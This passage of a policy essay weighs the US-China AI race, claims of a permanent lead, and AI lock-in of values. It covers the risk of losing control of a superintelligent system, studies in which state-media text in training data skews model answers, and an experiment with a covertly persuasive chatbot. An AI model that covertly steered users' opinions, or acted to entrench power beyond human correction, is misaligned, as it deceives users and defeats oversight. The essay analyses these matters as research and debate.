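All of this assumes that China is trying to overtake the United States at the frontier. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that there was little evidence China was in a winner-takes-all race to build AI that matches or exceeds humans, and that Americans who acted as if it were could bring one about. Ho also allows that Chinese companies may be aiming at something else, such as models that are nearly as good and much cheaper. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter,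 a service that gives developers access to many models, are Chinese, though Ho warns that this is weak evidence about the wider market.

Evidence since May 2025, when Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, makes his case harder to defend. Companies that run 151 million exchanges with a rival's model are plainly trying to keep up with it. Some of the Chinese papers that Cheung studied describe distillation for military use. Ho sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards general AI. Together, this evidence makes it untenable to see China as a bystander. It doesn't prove that the Chinese government expects a decisive victory or would refuse a verified agreement, and a company can copy its competitor simply to sell more.

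Observer reports Chinese concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop China catching up. Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China may have responded this way because it is determined to win, or because it noticed that Amodei asked for chip controls and cooperation in the same essay.

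In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei does not say which capabilities count, how far ahead China would have to be, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants it to have.

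Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the obstacle to pacing is in Washington and is psychological. People there told her that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could be comfortable with pacing, but nobody could clearly say how big a lead would be enough. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in the American debate keep describing China as about to win, citing a range of other Chinese strengths.

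She takes these strengths apart one by one.

- Talent. Famous researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
- Electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
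- Data. Chinese and American laboratories train largely on the same internet, where only about 1.1 per cent of the content is in Chinese. More and more of the improvement comes from specialised training data, and the Chinese industry that makes it is young.

Qian's point about chips is sound and is the most important one for a slowdown of a few months. Her argument from electricity per person is less convincing, because a government can send power to data centres however much each household consumes. Over a longer period, electricity would matter much more if China had more chips, which is why Arbel and Tokson count it as a possible Chinese advantage.

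She also warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating speed, since a nervous government can always find a reason why its current lead is too small. The history of the missile gap supports her, because the fear of being behind persisted after the evidence for it was gone. A government can still have a good reason to want a larger lead. A lead of 13 months, roughly what IFP's figures imply without copying, would give the United States time for several rounds of testing and reach the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. If a government named such a figure in advance, instead of seeking a lead "as large as possible" as Amodei proposes, critics could tell when a small lead was no longer a reason to avoid regulation.

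## The argument that an AI lead could become permanent

A target such as 13 months makes sense if a month's lead is worth about the same whenever a country has it. Some people expect AI to speed up its own development so much that a month's lead will soon be worth far more, and that a country a few months ahead at the right moment could stay ahead permanently. If they are right, the history of early typewriter makers and the first mobile networks is a poor guide to AI.

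### Why AI could differ from earlier technologies

A country that led in an earlier technology such as electricity still needed human engineers to find each improvement, and its rivals had engineers too. The owner of an AI model that can do research can add researchers by running more copies, up to the limit of its chips. If the copies work on AI itself, each improvement gives the owner better researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version of it an intelligence explosion. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, cites economic models in which automated AI research produces many years of progress in months.

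This argument is the best reason to set the historical cases aside. Pioneering firms often lost their markets when a better technology came along, but an AI pioneer might own the machine that invents the better technology. Some earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, as when machine tools made better machine tools and engineers designed new computers on old ones. But people supplied the ideas, and it takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer.

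An example with invented numbers shows how the loop could affect a lead. Suppose that a follower reaches every stage exactly six months after the leader. Progress is measured in months of work at today's pace. Better AI doubles the leader's research speed every half-year, so the leader makes 12 months of progress in the first half-year, 24 in the second, and so on.

| Time from now | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap in months of progress at today's pace |
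|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 months | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 year | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| 18 months | 90 | 42 | 48 |
| 2 years | 186 | 90 | 96 |

After two years, the follower is still six months behind, but that gap now represents as much progress as eight years would at today's pace.

Small changes to the example give very different results. If research reaches four times today's pace and then stops accelerating, the gap stops growing at 24 months of today's progress. If the follower can use the leader's AI for its own research as soon as the leader can, both accelerate together and the gap stays at six months of today's progress. A laboratory working at 16 times today's pace would make that much progress in about 11 days.

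Even in the version where the gap grows, the follower eventually reaches every level the leader has reached. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use it while it lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that a leader could do this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, the first country to automate AI research pulls away, turns its lead into weapons no rival can resist, and then stops every other AI programme by threat or force.

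### From Bostrom to a lead of "mere months"

The usual term for such a position is decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised it in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". He thought the outcome depended heavily on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next began and could then dominate. If it took decades, several projects would make the transition at the same time, and none would get far ahead. For anything in between, he thought either outcome was possible.

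Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024, that a short lead in superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage. His example was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI improved especially fast, he wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

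Aschenbrenner's numbers are consistent for a two-year lead. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so two years would be worth 20. But six months would be worth only five years. For a six-month lead to match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years, research would have to run at least 40 times as fast as it does now, and factories would have to produce the new weapons just as quickly. The coalition had spent those 20 to 30 years building its weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove that delay, though he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down.

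Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy them with swarms of tiny drones and shoot down whatever was left. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, and thinks a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A short lead might be useful even without the ability to disarm a nuclear power, since superhuman hacking requires no factories. But crippling a rival's computers would not remove the threat from its nuclear missiles.

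Aschenbrenner also argues that the lead makes safety possible. A country two years ahead could use some of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, while a country two months ahead would have to race through the most dangerous period without stopping. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules. He considers an earlier treaty fanciful, because either side could break out of it and win.

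Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan assumes a lot. China would have to let the American project finish without attacking it. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its rules, or disarm it with bearable losses. It would also have to care about safety once it had won, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The planned hotline with China shows some interest in safety, but using six months of a lead for safety would take a much stronger commitment.

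Aschenbrenner himself thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could take their key methods or finished models unless the laboratories tightened it very soon. By his own account, then, moving faster without better security would produce a lead that China could steal.

### How one actor's values could last

Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to fix the rules in place. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman studied how this might happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is at least as good as people at almost every kind of mental work. They define a feature of society as becoming locked in when the number of likely long-run outcomes for it drops sharply. The feature can still change afterwards, but only within a narrow range.

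The philosopher William MacAskill built on their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that no regime or ideology has been permanent so far because rulers die, their successors want different things, and nobody can write instructions that future officials are sure to follow. He then describes how a dominant power could use AGI to overcome these obstacles.

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it.
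2. It gives that AGI control of the police and the armed forces, or builds their robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original copy from time to time to check that the working versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

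Other technologies could have the same effect. If Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Leaders who stopped ageing would never have to hand over power. A government could also design its population, most of which might be digital, to agree with it, so that it would hardly need to watch anyone. MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen without a single world ruler, since two powers could build AIs to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely.

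MacAskill expects a ruler to secure permanent power in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure itself for another 20, then 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages (about 10,000 years), and the chance would fall further with each later stage. If the risk of failure instead started at 10 per cent and halved at every stage, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. Permanent power therefore requires the risk of failure to keep shrinking, which MacAskill expects because better technology brings better forecasts and fewer surprises.

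Nobody has tested any of this, and its supporters know how speculative it is. Holden Karnofsky, who popularized the idea of a decisive century on his blog, Cold Takes, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case in the post *Weak point in "most important century"* and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Riedel, whose informal notes he had relied on, later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, so the argument is now more careful than the one Karnofsky was worried about, though it still rests on reasoning about machines that do not exist.

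If lock-in is possible, it strengthens the third and fourth premises of the first-mover argument, because a short lead would be enough to give someone a lasting say. It does less to support haste, because every step in MacAskill's list depends on an AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended for as long as it runs. A developer that had skipped safety work to get there first would be the least able to build such an AI, and might lock in something nobody had chosen. Aschenbrenner also says he defends democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants societies that can correct their mistakes. That reason applies as much to Americans locking in their values as to a dictator doing so.

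### The Manhattan Trap

The objection that engages most closely with the case for a permanent lead comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The paper accepts the premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. It argues that, if both premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

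The first danger is war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a strong reason to destroy it. They could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers, conventional missiles or even a limited nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but that would be very hard given the electricity, chips and staff it would need. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. Chinese spies could also shrink the American lead by stealing the work, but stopping them would give China more reason to attack.

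The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it must be more likely if the advantage is decisive, because the leader can only get that far ahead if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. They argue that losing control must also be worse in that case, because a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's.

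The third danger is that the company, the project leader or the security officials who controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. A race would make them work quickly and in secret, so the public would have little chance to set limits first.

Supporters of speed can answer parts of this. Chinese leaders could take AI seriously enough to spend heavily on it without believing in superintelligence firmly enough to risk nuclear war, and that fairly describes the situation now. Rendall and colleagues accept that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not work. But they add that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The reply is also weakest during a visible intelligence explosion, when it matters most, because the explosion would remove most of the doubt that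 had kept the rival calm.

Supporters can also argue that holding back would not remove the risk of losing control if China then went ahead. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous. A country that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. But the example treats the 20 per cent as fixed. If stopping made China less likely to continue, and the figure fell below 10 per cent, the same country would stop.

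So the argument depends on what each side expects the other to do, and both supporters and opponents of racing have modeled it as a game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs that a supporter of racing would assume, then revises them to reflect its objections. The table shows one country's payoff in each case.

| Whose assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
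|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after their objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the supporters' version, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In Katzke and Futerman's version, a country prefers to hold back if its rival will. Under that version's numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

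Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from their version that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, but if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even the slightest doubt about the rival therefore gives it a reason to race. Their case depends on two further claims they make, that cooperation has benefits of its own and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. If cooperation were worth one extra point to each side, a country should hold back whenever its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

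These games assume that the only choices are to race or to hold back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third in 2025, in which each country deters the others from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but would not stop better methods and chips from spreading. Deterrence could also become more dangerous as projects got better at resisting hackers, because a country could then carry out its threat only with missiles.

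### Whether a large enough gap would open

Another objection is that no country would get far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI development as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that reaching a certain level gives a country power over every rival below it, even one only a level behind. But AI may improve so gradually that no single step is decisive. Level 30 might defeat level 15 but have little advantage over level 29.

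The size of the gap then depends on what the rival can do to close it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several things.

Theft is the quickest way for a rival to close the gap. On a five-level security scale, where the fifth level can stop the most determined operation by a well-resourced state, they put AI companies at about the second or third in 2025. They thought reaching the next two levels would take far more than a few months of quick fixes. A country that feared permanent defeat could also sabotage or bomb a data centre. Catching up is also easier than leading, since the follower can learn from the leader's models, as Chinese developers have done. And better AI does not immediately become military power. Drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, they suggest that an army's strength will depend mostly on having many weapons such as drones, and that robots that could build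 them quickly are improving more slowly than AI models.

Theft and copying are the strongest of these points, because both have already shortened the American lead. But they would matter less if AI research did speed up. A stolen model would go out of date faster than one does today, so a thief would have to keep stealing. In the example with the doubling speeds, a model obtained six months late would be two years of today's progress behind by the end of the first year. The thief would also need chips to run the model. On the estimate that American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, a Chinese laboratory could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. This is a good reply for supporters of speed, but the lasting lead would then come from chips and security, and neither depends on skipping tests.

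Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their points are not conclusive, since developers might use AI to secure their systems, and better methods might keep producing still better ones without diminishing returns. Even then, they argue, a decisive advantage requires some person or government to remain in control of the leading AI, and people are most likely to lose control of it during an intelligence explosion. This argument does not rule out a decisive lead, but it implies that one is less likely than an intelligence explosion, because a country would also have to stay in control throughout the explosion.

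Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States. They also think that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, though the distillation campaigns make this harder to accept. A supporter of speed might reply that China's intentions could change faster than the United States could rebuild a lead.

### How much AI research AI already does

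Amodei's case for pacing rests partly on the claim that AI already speeds up its own development. There is good evidence that progress has sped up. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In 2025 Amadori and colleagues cited METR's estimate that this length was doubling every seven months. By 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

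This allows a rough test of the invented example against real figures. A seven-month lead once meant that a developer's models could handle tasks about twice as long as its follower's could. At the new rate, the same lead means tasks nearly four times as long. But the lead may also have shrunk, to about four months on the latest figures for open-weight models, which at the new rate means tasks about 2.2 times as long. If so, faster progress has done little more than make up for the shorter lead. The comparison is crude, because the measurements of the lead come from different tests, and a model that can work for twice as long is not twice as powerful.

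These figures also don't show how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself, since the companies have also been spending far more on chips. Thomas Kwa of METR examined this in a post using Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026, though he was giving his own opinion and some of his colleagues disagree. He considers the possibility that work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If a researcher spends half the time writing code and the other half cannot go any faster, writing code ten times as fast raises the researcher's output by a factor of only about 1.8, and writing it instantly would only double it. A reader of his post described something similar in product development. When code took less effort to write, the reader's team could test more ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before.

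The companies' own evidence is hard to interpret. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 that drew on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the part about automated research in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were coarse. METR also had reason to distrust such answers, because experienced programmers in its 2025 experiment believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed now. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates research completely, which is a point in favour of those who expect acceleration.

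In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead "for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles have only begun, so the prediction could still come true, but neither the changes in which company led in 2025 nor the steady lag of Chinese models shows any sign of it yet.

If leads were starting to compound, the first signs would probably appear among American companies, because the gaps between them are small and measurable. One laboratory would stay ahead for a year or more, and its rivals would take longer to match each new model than the one before. A growing delay between American and Chinese models would also be evidence of compounding, especially if export controls had not tightened.

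As long as companies sell their best models within a few months, followers can use them for their own research, which speeds up along with the leader's. That would end if a laboratory kept a much better research model for itself. This would be the most important change, and outsiders would find it harder to see. Detecting it would require comparing how much AI speeds up work at the leading company and at its followers. METR independently assessed research acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, and a comparison would require the same kind of access to OpenAI, Google and at least one Chinese developer.

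## How AI companies' values and safety practices spread

A technological lead lets a country or company shape norms only if others adopt its values or habits, however long the lead lasts. Researchers can look for this directly in AI by comparing models from different countries and testing whether chatbots change their users' opinions. Export records and rival companies' published promises provide further evidence.

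### The views built into models

In the route that Drexel called encoded values, designers' choices spread as part of the product. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) looked for such choices in 19 models from eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Models give unstable answers when asked for their political opinions, so the researchers used an indirect method. They asked each model to describe 3,991 people with some political relevance, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also labelled the people using a set of 61 tags, such as support for or opposition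 to the European Union, and averaged the scores for each tag.

A single axis, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation between models and languages. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end. Answers varied with both the language used and the developer's home region, and the gap was widest when the two matched. Compared with Chinese models answering in Chinese, American models answering in English gave more favourable answers about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable answers about Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

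Models from the same country also differed. Google's model favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while the model from Elon Musk's xAI favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to xAI's, and Meta's were closer to Google's. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's, perhaps because Alibaba wants customers abroad and Baidu sells mainly at home. The White House hopes to spread models "founded on American values", but the values that spread would depend on which American company won the customers.

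Having each model judge its own text is a weakness of the method, because a warm score could come from writing warmly or from judging generously. Buyl and colleagues did not try to find the causes of the differences, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

### How state media gets into American models

One cause is the text that models learn from, which does not always favour the developer's country. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how the Chinese government's writing reaches models made by American companies. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use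 for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with the state's articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

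Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so researchers tested those models for memorised phrases. Given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models completed it between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the time. They completed these phrases at least as often as phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

Memorising a phrase need not change the views a model expresses, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was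 a democratic country. Unscripted articles from state-controlled papers, on the same topics and dates, had a weaker effect, so the scripts themselves mattered. The training also changed answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese, which people write in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Finally, the team put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. The effect was stronger in larger models. With an AI model as the judge, the Chinese answer was the more favourable one 69 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. These percentages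 measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much.

The pattern extends beyond China. A comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and governments differ in many ways besides their treatment of the press. The team has since repeated the main tests on current models and found the same pattern.

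China trails the United States in AI, but it has influenced the leading American models by publishing a great deal of free and repetitive text. The effect may be larger in languages with little other writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur.

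Developers, and the governments that regulate them, still matter. When members of Waight's team ranked nine current models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

### Whether a slanted model changes its users' minds

A model's slant spreads a norm only if the model's users come to share that slant. AI can persuade people when someone uses it for that purpose. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to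 give real money to Save the Children. Most of the advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

Conversations with AI can change people's opinions, and some of that change lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The research covered 19 models and more than 42,000 people in Britain. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, a conversation moved people by about 10 points on average on a 100-point scale.

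Simon reports that larger models persuaded better, but that training a model specifically to persuade helped more than size did. A country with a weaker model could therefore make up some of the leader's advantage. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven American models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The ability varied even among leading companies, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

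In all these experiments, the AI had instructions to argue for a position, which is different from a commercial chatbot simply leaning one way. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two cases. Models told to argue a side moved people towards it, but models that gave information with their natural lean had no detectable effect. The second result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to count.

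*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most realistic test. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

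The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject, and a slanted commercial model would face the same limit. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force its users to have. Simon similarly thinks that attention is harder to win than an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. That is too confident, because a secret campaign that worked would be hard to detect. But any government hoping to spread its values through ordinary use of its models should take the 1-point result seriously.

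People in the eight-week experiment already had a view on the policy, and a model might have more influence on subjects that its users know little about, such as the politics of a distant country. The experiment was also short, and nobody has measured the slower process that worries Buyl and colleagues, in which one or two models come to dominate a language or region and gradually shift the balance of everything that people write there.

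### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

Facial recognition is a more tangible product than a chatbot's opinions because it lets police watch people in ways they could not before. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses data on the global trade in surveillance AI. It reports that China exports substantially more of this technology than any other country and is much stronger in this trade than in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI and to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home.

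In an earlier version of the study, Beraja and colleagues found that China's exports of other advanced technologies did not tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies in the same way, and neither did American AI exports. This makes it less likely that autocracies buy Chinese cameras simply because they trade heavily with China. The imports also coincided with a wider decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions, so the economists suggested that China may be exporting its surveillance state.

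The word "may" is important there, because a government already planning a crackdown could buy cameras and weaken the courts as part of the same plan. The timing of the purchases, after unrest, fits this explanation. If it is right, the Chinese supplier makes repression easier but does not give the government the idea.

China also did not get this influence by being first. Researchers in California worked on facial recognition in the 1960s, and in 2014 Facebook announced a system almost as accurate as a person. The Brookings summary of the study attributes China's progress in facial recognition partly to government demand and access to large government datasets. Companies that had built products for the Chinese police could then sell them to other police forces. The case supports the Action Plan's theory that exporters can spread a practice, but not the claim that inventors do. It also raises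 a problem for Anthropic's hope that a lead in frontier models would let democracies set the norms, because a better American model would not stop an autocracy from buying a cheaper Chinese system that recognised faces in a crowd well enough.

Chinese chatbots and coding models are spreading too, mostly as open-weight models. Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16 per cent, according to researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. But customers can change a model's values. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and other subjects that the original avoided. Many customers will not retrain a model, but many of them use the models to write code,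 where opinions about Tiananmen Square rarely come up.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards each would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic wanted this kind of risk governance to be "exportable".

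Other companies did publish similar documents.

| Company | First framework | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had been developing the idea |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Governments were about to meet companies at a second summit, in Seoul |
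| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (in draft) | February 2025 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul was about to pass |

In the clearest case of an AI company setting a norm that its rivals adopted, the company was not the leading developer. When Anthropic set the norm in September 2023, its models were weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. ARC Evals, which helped shape the idea, had no model of its own.

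It is harder to say how much of this was copying. OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's and had a similar structure, with risk levels tied to safeguards. But OpenAI had already announced in October 2023 that it was writing such a policy, and both companies were responding to the same public worries and government. Anthropic's example probably influenced the form of OpenAI's framework more than the decision to have one. Diplomacy played a much larger role in the frameworks of February 2025. At Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. They had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anthropic's pause pledge had in effect become international, though nobody could enforce it.

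Since then, laws have begun to require safety frameworks. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A large developer that publishes a framework in California today may only be obeying the law, so its framework isn't evidence that it followed Anthropic's example. That example had its effect earlier, when it gave legislators a working document to build on, much as British licensing gave other countries a model for regulating embryo research. The legal version can also be weaker than the original. Zvi Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB-53 separate from its own policy, and he sees this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another that they intend to follow.

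### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The company aims to show that a responsible practice is possible and then let competition push other companies into adopting it. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes, he says that when candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

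This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is one chief executive's account of his own company's success. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, though he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

Mowshowitz also reports a more important concession, that a company can run this race from second place or joint first. If so, the race to the top is a reason to be close to the front, but not to be ahead of everyone else, because it works only if talented people want to work at the company and its rivals fear losing them. The spread of safety frameworks from 2023 fits this well.

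After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, OpenAI soon made the same commitment. No law required it, so this looks much more like copying than the frameworks of 2025 do. But according to Mowshowitz, the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because it would expose their trade secrets.

His main objection is that Anthropic pushes its rivals to build faster by building the most capable models it can, while its safety practices push them to be more careful. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because the industry's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Although outsiders can see the practices that spread, they cannot observe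 how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

### Dropping the promise to pause

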